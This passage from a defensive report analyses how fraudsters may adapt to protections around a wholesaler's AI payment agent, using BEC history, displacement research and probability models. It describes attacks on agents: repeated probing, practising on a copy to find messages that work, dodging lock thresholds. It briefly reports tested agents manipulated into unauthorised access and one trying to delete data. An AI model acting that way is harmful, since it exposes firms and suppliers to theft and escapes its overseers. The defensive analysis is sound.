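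UK Finance objects that the method undercounts slow frauds such as romance and investment scams, which are increasing. Frontier acknowledges this and draws no conclusion about long-running scams. The undercount could also hide displacement, because a criminal who switched from a quick fraud to a slow one would appear in this data to have stopped offending.

Frontier looked for displacement directly. It estimates that consumers' losses on international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the refund rules also exclude, rose from £59 million to £153 million. However, the cryptocurrency losses were growing before the regulator settled the policy and fell slightly after it took effect. Many firms had also already included them in the main figures. Frontier says it can't tell from the numbers whether the international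 rise is displacement or would have happened regardless.

The people Frontier interviewed had fewer doubts. Many described fraud moving from one payment method to another, and one compared it to a balloon that bulges elsewhere when squeezed. Frontier also cites a study of 1.19 million posts on criminal forums, in which talk of ways round anti-fraud technology increased after firms deployed it. On this basis, the technical report calls the evidence that fraudsters changed their focus "clear". Frontier Economics' slides for a webinar a week later, *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), say only that fraud "may have been displaced", which is a fairer summary. Bankers see fraud move all the time, but saying so also supports their case that technology companies should share the cost. The regulator, the PSR, says that "criminals are adapting".

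There was also some diffusion of benefits. Many firms told Frontier that the monitoring they had bought for refundable fraud also helped them catch other kinds. Several others, especially smaller ones, said it had taken staff and money away from tackling those other kinds.

If the whole £39 million increase in international losses was displacement, the policy still reduced fraud by £34 million a year. It is less clear whether the policy was worth the money. In its slides, Frontier puts the benefits at £73 million and the costs at £44 million to £56 million. When it counts the international losses as a cost and adds an £18 million benefit from frauds not yet reported, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

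Some firms reported that after they tightened controls on large payments, fraudsters told victims to make several smaller ones instead. In July 2025 the average claim involved two payments, compared with a long-run average of 1.7. Although deceived people authorised these payments, fraudsters could use the same trick on an agent with a £1,000 limit, which makes this small finding the most important one for the wholesaler.

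### Forecasts for the wholesaler

These forecasts assume that the wholesaler no longer lets the agent edit bank details, phones suppliers about every change, checks payees' names and limits unattended payments to new accounts. They cover the following year and are listed from most to least likely. The order is a judgement, because nobody has yet measured how criminals respond when a company protects a payment agent.

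| Rank | Forecast | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests to redirect payments keep arriving at about the same rate | They fall by more than half, while similar companies get as many as before |
| 2 | More of the fraudulent invoices are for slightly less than £1,000 | Fraudulent invoices are no more common just below the limit than genuine ones |
| 3 | More of the fraud comes from fake suppliers that pass the name check | A check of every new supplier finds no fakes, and fraudulent requests still mostly fail the name check |
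| 4 | Criminals try to replace a supplier's phone number before its bank details | No fraudulent bank change follows a request to update a phone number |
| 5 | More requests name an account abroad | Foreign accounts are no more common in fraudulent requests than before |
| 6 | Requests move to nights and weekends | Their timing doesn't change |

The wholesaler will keep receiving the same fraudulent requests. A criminal who sends a thousand emails can't see which companies phone their suppliers, or learn from the agent's standard reply why he failed. One more email costs him almost nothing, so he has little reason to take the wholesaler off his list. This forecast would be wrong if criminals shared lists of companies that check, because fraud attempts would then shift from the wholesaler to its neighbours.

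**Thefts shrink to fit the limit.** Card fraud and authorised payment fraud both moved towards smaller amounts after banks made large ones harder. A criminal might also guess the £1,000 limit because it is a round number. He can't choose the size of a genuine debt, but he can choose suppliers that send small bills, or imitate charges that companies often pay without a purchase order, such as courier fees and software subscriptions. The limit of £1,500 on each new account means he needs another mule for every £1,500, so small thefts may not pay him well. The wholesaler can test this forecast by comparing fraudulent invoices with genuine ones. If 5% of genuine invoices are for between £800 and £999, and only two of the next 40 fraudulent ones (also 5%) are in that range, criminals aren't aiming at the limit.

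**Offenders register fake suppliers whose names pass the check.** British fraud has grown where the name check doesn't help. A group that already redirects invoices could most easily do this by registering a company called Harlow Taps (UK) Ltd, opening an account in that name, and writing to customers of the real Harlow Taps Ltd. The name on the invoice then matches the account. This ranks below small thefts because the group has to register a company, get past a bank's identity checks and persuade the wholesaler to add a supplier. The agent should also refuse to pay without a matching order. No real supplier will complain, so someone has to confirm that each of the year's new suppliers delivered something.

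**The criminal changes the phone number first.** A criminal who is already writing to the company needs only one more email to replace the number on file, so this is a very small step. It ranks fourth only because he has to know that the wholesaler makes the call, and most criminals won't bother to find out. The wholesaler can watch for this with little effort by recording every request to update a supplier's contact details, including the ones it refuses.

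**Accounts move abroad.** The rise in international fraud makes this plausible, but the wholesaler isn't a typical victim. Most of the British losses came from consumers, who may not know where a payee's account should be. Even a tired employee should notice if a Birmingham plumber switches to a Lithuanian bank account, and the payment system can block such changes until a manager approves them. The danger is greater with suppliers that really are foreign. If the wholesaler buys taps from Italy, it should take particular care when phoning that supplier.

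**Criminals may switch to working at night.** Displacement to other times had the highest rate of any type in Guerette and Bowers's review, but on only 31 observations. An agent that reads email overnight seems to make this switch more likely. With the new measures in place, though, a criminal gains little by emailing at night, because the account number still has to be confirmed by phone during office hours.

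The wholesaler can't properly test most of these forecasts alone. If it normally receives ten fraudulent requests a year, it will receive five or fewer by chance in about one year in fifteen. The agent's vendor could combine the requests that hundreds of customers receive and see a change within months. The wholesaler should ask for those figures when it renews the contract. In the meantime, it should keep a dated record of every fraudulent request, with the amount, the account's country, the result of the name check and the hour it arrived.

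## Estimating how fast offenders will learn

The forecasts for the wholesaler concern where criminals will go next with the skills they already have. Criminals also improve over several years. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing distinguishes displacement from this longer-term change, which it calls adaptation, where offenders as a whole discover new weaknesses after a measure has been in place for some time. Phoning suppliers might stop nearly every redirected payment this year but far fewer in 2030, so the wholesaler needs some idea of how long each measure will stay effective.

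### Crime as an arms race

In *Gearing Up Against Crime*, Ekblom (1997) compared crime and prevention to an arms race, in which each side keeps adapting to the other's last move. Ekblom, then a researcher at the British Home Office, told designers that every preventive measure eventually becomes obsolete and that they should aim for ones that last longer.

Safes are the classic example. Ekblom (2015), in *Terrorism*, lists thermic lances and diamond-tipped drills among burglars' tools, and manganese steel, heat-conducting copper and internet-connected alarms among safe makers' defences. In Victorian times, the American bank burglar George Bliss bought new combination locks as they came on the market and studied how they worked. He then invented a small wire device and hid it under the dial of a bank's safe. When he returned a night or two later, marks on the wire showed him which numbers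 the bank used, and he only had to work out their order. A fraud group that bought a payment agent to practise on would be doing much the same.

Many burglars who could not have invented Bliss's device could have used it. Ekblom argues that a few skilled pioneers have effects far beyond their own crimes because amateurs pick up their methods. He compares a standard car lock to a potato crop of a single variety, which one disease can destroy, because once one thief learns to beat the lock, the rest soon learn too. He therefore prefers standards that set how well a lock must perform and let manufacturers meet them in different ways.

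Honest businesses can also make crime easier when they change how they operate. Small shops with counters and plenty of staff had become very hard to steal from, but supermarkets replaced them because they sold more, and theft became easy again. Owners tolerated the losses for a while before introducing store detectives and electronic tags. Replacing an accounts clerk with an agent is a similar change, because the company saves money but no longer has a clerk who might get suspicious.

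The arms race model is better at predicting that offenders will adapt than how soon. Ekblom admits that evolutionary thinking does not clearly help predict offenders' next moves in detail, and he wrote in 1997 that little was known systematically about how they develop new methods. Any estimate of their speed has to come from the history of particular frauds.

### How fraud groups learn

The simplest way to learn is to try several things and keep what works. In 2026 Cisco Talos published a study of logs that AI tools had left on computers used by suspected criminals and people hunting for security flaws. One of these users ran a bulk email system that sent a privacy notice under five subject lines in strict rotation. The system recorded which version each person received and whether they opened it. The operator wanted to find active mailboxes and apparently planned to advertise a mobile game,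 but a fraud group could use the same method to compare five ways of asking for a change of bank details.

Copying is quicker because someone else has already made the mistakes. A French-speaking operator in the study collected published research on a flaw in web software and extended other people's demonstration code into a system for stealing passwords and access keys. The operator's target list contained 9,180 computers, and the files Talos recovered held data from 54 of them. Groups can also buy capabilities they can't build themselves. The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into networks, learned about their victims through paid services that collect leaked data and scan the internet.

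The group can also find someone who already knows the answer. An employee of the agent's vendor could explain which checks the agent makes, and a bookkeeper at the supplier could say who answers the phone. A group may also plant its own insider. The FBI describes a North Korean scheme that reportedly sent thousands of people to get hired as remote IT workers, some of whom used their access to steal company data.

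The wholesaler's standard refusal, which gives no reasons, slows down trial and error but doesn't protect against an insider. The phone check is harder to learn a way around, because knowing about the call doesn't help a criminal who can't answer the supplier's phone. Ekblom recommends measures like this that remain hard to beat even when the offender knows how they work.

### Business email compromise since 2013

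In the usual history of business email compromise (BEC), criminals first impersonated chief executives, then suppliers, and later moved on to payroll, hijacked mailboxes and cloned voices. SecurityWeek dates the popularity of "fake CEO" fraud to 2013 and mentions later variations involving suppliers, lawyers and property sales.

The FBI's early warnings don't quite fit this order. In 2014 the FBI described forged supplier emails as a twist on an existing scam, with an average loss of about $55,000. But the FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise* (2015) lists three versions found in complaints received since 2009. In one, a fake supplier asks for payment to a new account. In another, the criminal forges or hijacks an executive's email. In the third, the criminal hacks an employee's personal email and sends payment requests to the company's business contacts. Fake suppliers and fake executives were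 therefore both in use from early on, and criminals added methods without giving up the old ones.

The table shows when each method appears in the FBI's warnings or in press accounts of them. The last column is mostly inference, because the warnings rarely explain why criminals changed their approach.

| Method | Dates | Defence it avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Fake executive | Popular from 2013 | Staff's willingness to question an odd payment |
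| Fake supplier | In complaints since 2009, warning in 2014 | Matching payments to real debts |
| Hijacked mailbox | In the January 2015 warning, prominent by 2018 | Filters and staff looking for false addresses |
| Payroll diversion by email | Rare before January 2018 | Checks that cover only supplier payments |
| Fake executive in an online meeting, sometimes with a cloned voice | 2019 to 2021 | Distrust of requests made only by email |

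There is direct evidence for the defence in the third row. NetSec.News' *FBI'S 2018 Internet Crime Report Shows Massive Increase in BEC Attack Losses* says security products were getting better at blocking forged addresses but couldn't stop messages from hijacked accounts. A criminal inside a supplier's mailbox can also join an existing email thread about a real invoice. In 2015 the FBI advised companies' staff to answer business emails by forwarding them to an address they type in themselves, because a reply to a lookalike address goes to the criminal. That advice fails when the criminal controls the real mailbox, because he can read the forwarded email there.

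Payroll diversion gives the best indication of how fast a new method spreads. The FBI's *Cybercriminals Utilize Social Engineering Techniques To Obtain Employee Credentials* describes one form, in which criminals stole employees' logins, changed where their pay went and added email rules to hide the alerts. The FBI knew of about 17 payroll diversion cases in 2017 and about 47 by July 2018. BEC groups found an easier method, emailing the payroll department while posing as the employee. According to the FBI's *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam*, there were few reports of this version before January 2018 and 1,053 complaints over the next 18 months.

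So a method can go from rare to routine in about a year and a half, although some of the increase may reflect better reporting. But this method still accounted for only a small share of BEC losses. Its losses averaged $7,904 and totaled $8.3 million, while all BEC cost victims about $1.2 billion in 2018 alone.

Online meetings gave criminals another opening when the pandemic sent office staff home. The FBI describes criminals who took over an executive's email account and invited employees to a meeting. They showed a still photograph of the executive, with no sound or with a cloned voice, and blamed a technical fault. Then they asked employees to transfer money, either in the meeting's chat or in a later email. Employees had become used to bad connections, so the criminals didn't have to defeat a security product.

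In January 2015 the FBI also recommended confirming significant transactions through a second channel, such as a phone call, that the parties set up early in their relationship and outside email. None of the methods in the table defeats a call that the company makes to a number it already holds. A cloned voice would defeat such a call only if the criminal also got control of the phone receiving it.

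Phone checks may have lasted for more than a decade partly because so many companies don't make them, and criminals find it easier to defraud those companies than to learn how to beat the call. If most companies phoned, criminals would have a much better reason to learn, and the checks might not last as long.

### Getting the passcode from the cardholder

Card fraudsters adapted when one-time passcodes became a common check. Banks confirm many online purchases by sending a passcode to the cardholder's phone, so stolen card details alone are no longer enough. Criminals now trick cardholders into revealing the codes, which UK Finance says are used to make single purchases or to add the card to a digital wallet. The wallet may be worth more to the criminal, who can use it for several purchases.

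UK losses to remote purchase fraud fell from £452.6 million in 2020 to £360.5 million in 2023, then rose to £423.5 million in 2025. The number of cases rose by half between 2023 and 2025. Passcodes and related checks may have held criminals back for about three years, until enough of them had learned to deceive cardholders. The figures can't establish this, because online spending and the supply of stolen card details also changed. Losses in 2025 were still below their 2020 level and the average theft was much smaller, so the passcodes had become less effective but were still useful.

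At the wholesaler, the employee who phones suppliers is in the cardholder's position. A criminal who can't answer the supplier's phone may ring her instead, claim to be returning her call and read out the new account number. She should hang up and dial the number on file, even if she did leave a message that morning.

### When the target is software

BEC groups learned slowly partly because they had to practise on people, who take hours to answer and who warn their colleagues about odd requests. An AI agent can answer in seconds and may not connect one attempt with the next.

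If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses a 1% chance per attempt.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

An agent that refuses 99% of fraudulent requests is therefore not very safe if a criminal can keep asking. The wholesaler can limit the criminal's chance of success to about 5% by locking a supplier's bank details after five failed requests and keeping them locked until an employee has investigated.

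The wholesaler needs the lock to count failures for each supplier and for the whole inbox. If it counts them only by sender, a criminal with 60 email addresses gets 300 attempts, and if it counts them only by supplier, he can get the same number by making five attempts on each of 60 suppliers. A patient criminal can also stay under a weekly limit. If a rule refers a supplier to a person after three requests in a week, he can send two a week without triggering it, which gives him 104 attempts in a year and a 65% chance of success.

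These figures assume that attempts are independent. If they aren't, the true chance of success could be higher or lower. Suppose 1% of possible messages always fool the agent and the other 99% never do. A criminal who sends the same message 300 times then has only a 1% chance of success. One operator in the Cisco Talos study tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website without getting in. If each password had an independent one-in-a-million chance of working, the operator would have had an 85% chance of success. But if the right password isn't on the list, every attempt will fail.

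Learning makes the criminal's chances better than the table suggests. If his first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises that chance by one percentage point, he has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 43% chance in ten. Defences tested only against a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

Practising on his own copy of the agent helps him even more, because the lock counts only the attempts that the wholesaler receives. If he practises until he finds a message that works 30% of the time, he has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

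Shared software also changes how losses are spread between companies. If a thousand companies each receive one fraudulent request with a 1% chance of success, and the results are independent, about ten companies lose money. If they all use identical agents with identical settings, there is a 99% chance that none of them loses anything and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is still ten, but an insurer would much prefer independent results. The companies would too, because when their agents are identical, a criminal who tests a hundred different messages on his own copy has a 63% chance of finding one that works on all of them. Real companies have different rules and records, which makes this extreme case unlikely, but the risk is still a good reason for the wholesaler to change some of the vendor's default settings.

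### What an attempt is worth

A criminal also has to make money. His expected profit from an attempt is

expected profit = chance of success × amount kept − cost of the attempt

Offenders keep less than they steal, because mules take a share and banks freeze some of the money. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze the proceeds of 3,900 frauds and succeeded with 58% of the money. The average attempted theft in those cases was almost $300,000, so that percentage is a poor guide to thefts of a few hundred pounds.

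Cheaper research makes small payments worth stealing. Under the formula, a criminal with a 1% chance of success whose attempts cost £15 each must keep at least £1,500 from each success to break even. If software cuts the cost to £1, he needs only £100, and nearly every small firm pays invoices that large. At that cost, if he keeps £500 from each success, he makes an average profit of £4 per attempt.

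The same calculation helps in choosing defences. Halving the chance of success to 0.5% still leaves the criminal a profit of £1.50 per attempt. A measure that forces him to do £20 of extra work on each company turns his £4 profit into a £16 loss, even if his chance of success stays at 1%. A phone check should do better because it both adds work and reduces his chance of success. Cisco Talos reports that the small community association that received one of these cheap frauds escaped because its treasurer phoned the chair.

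The formula leaves out the cost of developing a method. If a group spends £20,000 finding one that works on 10% of the companies using a particular agent, and each success is again worth £500, it makes £49 per company contacted and has to contact about 410 companies to recover its money. That is worthwhile for an agent with 5,000 customers but not for one with 50. A small firm can therefore become a target because the agent it uses is popular, even if no criminal has heard of the firm.

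### What criminals do with AI

Cisco Talos found people using AI to write malware, expand criminal operations and look for security flaws. Its main conclusion about learning is that existing skill largely determines what people achieve. Novices built tools that worked but did little, and struggled to improve them, while skilled users built systems that surprised the researchers.

One novice wanted software to knock websites offline and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could be used in such attacks. The AI model supplied the basic tool, but the novice understood so little about programming that every fault meant another long exchange with the model. At the other extreme, the operators of Hephaestus divided break-ins among more than a dozen specialised agents with 15 written playbooks. The system could handle every step from researching a victim to keeping lasting access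 without human involvement, and it was used successfully several times, mainly in Southeast Asia.

The bulk emailer is a more useful guide to BEC groups. This operator understood email well, including how providers limit suspicious senders, but was much weaker at programming. AI built and ran most of the system, but it also introduced many of the faults it later worked to repair. According to Google's reports, none of the messages passed a standard authentication check at any point in the recorded period. A BEC group is probably in a similar position. It knows how accounts departments work and can now get the programming done without hiring a programmer, though not necessarily well.

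Only a few of the cases involved fraud. In one, an operator who was probably Russian-speaking built a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency and told it never to reveal that it was an AI. None of the published cases involved a payment agent. The sample also over-represents careless criminals, because careful ones would delete the logs. Talos may therefore have underestimated what the best groups can do, and its cases can't be used to estimate how common any of these uses are.

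### Defenders learn too

Banks have been learning too. UK Finance reports that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. In remote banking, the share they stopped rose from 65% to 70% in a year, and losses fell by 27% even though the number of successful cases rose.

Vendors of AI agents can fix a weakness much faster than car makers could. When Ekblom was writing, it took about ten years to replace half of Britain's cars, so once thieves learned to open a particular car model, the weakness stayed on the road for years. A vendor can correct every customer's agent in a day, because the agents are uniform enough for one repair to work on all of them, as one attack does.

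But the vendor has to hear about the attack first. If a supplier asks about its missing money after 30 days and the vendor then needs two days to issue a fix, criminals can use the method for 32 days. Cutting the repair time to one day would only reduce this to 31. If the supplier's second contact reports within three days that the payment hasn't arrived, the period falls to at most five days. This assumes that the wholesaler tells the vendor, but Ekblom notes that companies are reluctant to report crimes that might embarrass them.

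Many criminals also see no need to learn anything new. One operator in the Cisco Talos study used AI for much of the work of running servers, but made money by logging in to other people's file-sharing programs with blank, default or weak passwords. The operator had access to 814 copies of one program, most of which still used the program's name as the password. The method worked on only 68 of more than 8,800 copies of another program. Complaints to the FBI have described fraudsters posing as a supplier with a new bank account since 2009, and the trick still works on companies that don't check.

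For the wholesaler, a filter for suspicious wording may last only weeks once a capable group starts testing against the same agent. The £1,000 limit will keep reducing losses even after criminals guess it. The phone check should last for years, and the first sign of trouble will probably be a call from someone who claims to be a supplier and says there is no need to ring back. Removing the agent's permission to edit bank details should last longest, because no message can make the agent use a permission it doesn't have. The wholesaler is most likely to lose that protection by switching the permission back on during a busy month.

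## Measuring whether the measures worked

If the wholesaler phones suppliers for a year and loses nothing to fraud, it still won't know whether the calls helped. Even without the calls, it could expect to lose nothing in about four years out of five, so it would need about 15 years without a loss before luck became an unlikely explanation. A year without losses could also mean the criminal has moved to another part of the business, or nobody has noticed the theft yet.

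### What to count instead of losses

The wholesaler can count failed attempts, which are much more common than successful ones. It can also measure how quickly it reacts and how much trouble it causes honest suppliers, but all three figures can be misleading.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts, by scene | Which measure stops the fraud | A rise may mean more attempts or better detection |
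| Attempted changes of bank details | How often criminals try | A request that fooled everybody counts as genuine |
| Payments just below the limit | Whether criminals have guessed the limit | Honest suppliers split their bills too |
| Time to detection | How long a fraud can continue | It leaves out frauds that nobody has found |
| Money recovered | How fast the company and the banks react | It looks best when there is a lot to recover |
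| Honest payments wrongly stopped | What the measures cost suppliers | It falls if employees stop checking |

The total number of blocked attempts is of little use unless the wholesaler also records which measure stopped each one. Suppose a check on senders' addresses stopped eight of last year's ten fraudulent requests and the phone call caught the other two. This year the address check stopped three and the phone call caught seven. The total hasn't changed and no money is missing, but more of the criminals are probably writing from hijacked mailboxes, and the wholesaler now depends mostly on the phone call.

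A successful fraudulent request looks genuine until the real supplier complains, so the most recent months look better than they were. Frontier Economics used a six-month cut-off for this reason, and the wholesaler could similarly wait 90 days before adding a month to its records.

Payments just below £1,000 may have an innocent explanation. A plumber who notices that the wholesaler pays small bills overnight has a good reason to send two bills for £900 instead of one for £1,800.

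Average time to detection can rise because detection has improved. If the wholesaler found three frauds after 5, 10 and 15 days, the average is 10 days. If an audit then uncovers a fourth after 200 days, the average rises to 57.5 days. The recovery rate can also mislead. A company that recovers £30,000 of a stolen £40,000 has a rate of 75% but is still down £10,000. A company that has £900 stolen and recovers none of it has a rate of zero, yet it has lost £9,100 less.

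The people who supply the figures may also have reasons to distort them. Hartel and Junger warn that crime data contain systematic errors because offenders, victims and police sometimes have no interest in accuracy. Police might inflate the crime rate to get more funding, for example. The agent's vendor would like to report many blocked attacks, and an employee who skipped a phone call would rather not record the omission. The wholesaler should take its counts from the payment system and the phone log where it can.

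### A fair comparison

A June 2026 draft on AI in finance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for the financial system, describes a large bank whose AI agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud. The draft credits the agent with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% between the first half of the bank's 2025 financial year and the same period in 2026. The agent may have helped, but losses could have fallen for other reasons, and the draft gives no figures for similar banks without the agent.

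In his guide for police, Guerette recommends measuring crime in three groups, both before and after the change. The first group gets the measure. The second is the group that displaced crime would probably target. The third is a control group, which resembles the first but should be unaffected by the measure.

The baseline should cover at least a full year because fraud has busy seasons. It also shouldn't consist only of an unusually bad year, such as the one that prompted a company to tighten its checks, because fraud would probably fall after such a year even without new measures (regression to the mean).

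Diffusion of benefits can spoil a control group. If the bank closes mule accounts that the protected companies report, fraud falls in both groups, and the measure looks less effective than it is.

Guerette says there must be a logical reason to expect crime to move to the displacement group, other projects must not affect it, and it must be a sensible size. For supplier payments, the obvious candidates are customer refunds and staff expenses at the same companies. All invoice fraud against British businesses would be far too large a group, because six displaced cases would go unnoticed among the 1,217 that banks recorded in 2025.

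The wholesaler is too small to run such a study, but its bank could. Suppose the bank has 700 business clients whose agents pay suppliers, and each client, like the wholesaler, can expect one successful fraud every five years. The bank could require phone checks at 200 randomly chosen clients in the first year, another 250 in the second and the last 250 in the third. If the checks did nothing, the bank would expect 40 frauds among the first 200 clients in the first year. It could compare their actual fraud rate with that of the 500 clients still waiting.

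The order has to be random because clients who volunteer to go first are probably already more careful. Some clients will object to waiting two years for protection, but the bank may not have enough staff to help all 700 change their procedures at once. The design's main weakness is that the control group shrinks every year and then disappears. Guerette notes that displacement may appear only gradually, so the bank could miss criminals who take three years to adapt.

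### The weighted displacement quotient

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised a way to compare the three groups in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (2003). Their weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) is

WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A is the number of crimes in the protected group, B the number in the group that crime may move to, and C the number in the control group. The 0 means before the measure and the 1 means after. Dividing by C adjusts for changes that affect all three groups, such as a general rise in fraud.

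Suppose the bank's first 200 clients suffered 40 supplier payment frauds in the year before phone checks and 20 in the year after. Frauds involving their refunds and expenses rose from 30 to 36. The 500 clients without the checks had 100 supplier payment frauds in both years. The denominator is 20/100 − 40/100 = −0.20, and the numerator is 36/100 − 30/100 = 0.06. The quotient is 0.06 ÷ −0.20 = −0.3, so displacement cancelled 30% of the gain. The 200 clients still had 14 fewer frauds across both categories.

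If A fell, the quotient has a simple interpretation:

| WDQ | Meaning | B in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | B improved even more than A | Falls from 30 to below 10 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Diffusion of benefits added to the gain | Falls to between 10 and 30 |
| 0 | No displacement or diffusion | Stays at 30 |
| Between 0 and −1 | Displacement cancelled part of the gain | Rises to between 30 and 50 |
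| −1 | Displacement cancelled all of it | Rises to 50 |
| Below −1 | Displacement was larger than the gain | Rises above 50 |

Guerette's guide applies the formula to a police project in a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England. Crime fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 nearby, while it rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The guide gives the quotient as 0.411, but those counts produce 0.26. Both figures indicate diffusion of benefits, though the correct one indicates less.

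The quotient means little unless A clearly fell. If fraud against the protected clients had risen from 40 to 50 while B rose from 30 to 36, the quotient would be 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 0.6, which looks like diffusion of benefits even though fraud rose in both groups. If A had fallen only from 40 to 39, the same rise in B would give −6, which looks like severe displacement but mostly reflects division by a very small number. Guerette advises against analysing displacement if crime in the target group hasn't fallen.

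A poor control group can also change the result greatly. If frauds among the control clients had fallen from 100 to 80 for some unrelated reason, the quotient would drop from −0.3 to −1, even with the same figures for A and B.

Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, used the quotient to study a 2005 police operation in Camden, New Jersey, and acknowledged that it has methodological limits. One problem is that the formula gives no margin of error. In the bank's example, chance alone would often change B by eight frauds from one year to the next, so it could easily explain a rise of six. Even if the other counts were exactly right, the quotient could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.1 to +0.5. The fall from 40 to 20 is much harder to attribute to chance, so the bank could reasonably conclude that phone checks work, but it couldn't say whether any fraud had moved.

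The quotient also counts every fraud equally, whatever its size. If the 20 prevented frauds would have cost £23,000 each and the six extra ones cost £2,000 each, displacement offset 30% of the prevented cases but less than 3% of the prevented losses. The bank should calculate the quotient for both cases and losses.

### Testing the company's own process

None of these figures includes undetected fraud. Planned tests can help estimate how much there is, because the company knows in advance that every test request is fraudulent.

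Suppose the wholesaler's finance manager slips 20 fake requests into the year's real ones, using dummy suppliers and accounts that the wholesaler owns. The checks catch 18 of them, or 90%. If the checks also catch nine real frauds, they have probably missed about one. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 tests, and it assumes that the fake requests are as hard to spot as real frauds. But it gives the manager a reason to look for a tenth fraud, which a count of blocked attempts would not.

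Tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid. A large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without authorisation, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a report on the FSB's final guidance.

An agent can pass a long run of tests and still be unsafe. The FSB's draft warns that some of agents' wrong actions may appear only in live use. For example, a test may use a made-up supplier with three tidy invoices, while a real supplier has ten years of disputes, credit notes and address changes that a criminal could exploit.

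If the wholesaler sends the same 20 test requests every quarter, its employees will start to recognise them, and the vendor may adjust the agent until it passes. The wholesaler could keep half the tests to compare one quarter with the next, and replace the other half with versions of whatever criminals have recently tried.

### Sharing near misses

A near miss is a fraud that got past at least one check before another stopped it. The wholesaler may see only a few a year, but the vendor's customers together may see thousands. In a response to the FSB's consultation, Stephen T pointed out that agent activity can look low-risk to each institution but be high-risk when combined. If a criminal emails twelve companies asking them to pay different suppliers at the same account number, each company sees one odd email, but anyone with all twelve reports can recognize the shared account as a mule account.

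A useful near-miss report would give the account number, the stage of the fraud the criminal reached, the check that stopped him, and the agent's model and version. Pooled reports can help find patterns in these details, but they are a poor way to rank companies, because a company that phones every supplier will report more near misses than one that never checks, and so will look like the riskier customer.

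Several reporting schemes existed by late 2026, but none was designed for this purpose. British police and the FBI take fraud reports, mostly from people who have lost money. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, relies largely on press coverage, and newspapers are unlikely to report on an invoice that a clerk refused to pay. The EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include paying suppliers. A California law passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, a category meant for catastrophes.

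Finance has made more progress, but only in written guidance. DIGIT lists sharing information about cyber threats among the 12 practices that the FSB published in October 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) noted in its consultation response that the draft already covered sharing incidents and near misses. The practices are voluntary and apply to financial institutions, so the wholesaler's bank might share reports because of them, but the wholesaler and its vendor have no duty to do so under them.

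Some evidence suggests that the gap extends beyond payment fraud. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in 2024 that UK regulation had no effective framework for reporting AI incidents. Oxford Economics' *Measuring AI incidents and impacts in the US financial sector*, produced with the technology company HCLTech, found few consistent ways to identify, measure and disclose such incidents.

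Companies may not be in a hurry to close this gap. OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, published results from an October 2025 workshop where participants could choose up to two actions that would most strengthen resilience against risks from outside suppliers. Only 4% chose mandatory incident reporting, compared with 52% for new laws on AI providers. Some of the others may have supported reporting but preferred two other actions. For now, the easiest arrangement is probably for the agent's vendor to collect reports from its customers, remove their names and send back a monthly summary.

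### When to rewrite the script

Hartel and Junger cite research by Richard Clayton which concluded that a "fit and forget" approach to preventing internet crime is bound to fail. The wholesaler's crime script describes one agent with particular permissions and limits, so changes to the agent can make the script wrong even if criminals do nothing new. The company should decide in advance which events require a review.

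A company can't assume that a new model will understand instructions the way the old one did, though a replacement clerk probably would. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board dropped from its final guidance a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

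The wholesaler may not know that the model has changed, because providers sometimes replace it without adequate notice, according to the FSB's draft. The contract should require notice and, if possible, let the wholesaler return to the previous version. The wholesaler should rerun its tests whenever its own agent's model changes, and rewrite only the scenes where the results differ. Rewriting the whole script for every release would be impractical. The FCA's *The Mills Review* counted more than 20 frontier models released since late 2025.

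**A new tool or permission.** Suppose the vendor offers a feature that lets the agent phone suppliers itself. It would save ten hours a year, but the agent would then both receive the request and record the call that confirms it. The wholesaler should rewrite scene 6 before turning the feature on, and would probably leave it off.

In its final guidance, the FSB asks financial firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. Raising a payment limit moves that trigger and can make an unprofitable fraud profitable. A criminal who spends £15 on each attempt and has a 1% chance of success loses at least £5 per attempt on average if he can steal at most £1,000. If the limit rises to £5,000, he can make up to £35 per attempt on average.

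If about 20 of the wholesaler's 400 monthly invoices are normally for between £800 and £999, a month with 30 or more should happen by chance only once every few years. When it does happen, somebody should phone the suppliers concerned, starting with those whose bank details are new. If there is an innocent explanation, such as a plumber who has started splitting his bills, the script can stay as it is. If nobody can explain the extra invoices, the wholesaler should suspend unattended payments to new accounts until it has worked out which scene of the script it got wrong.
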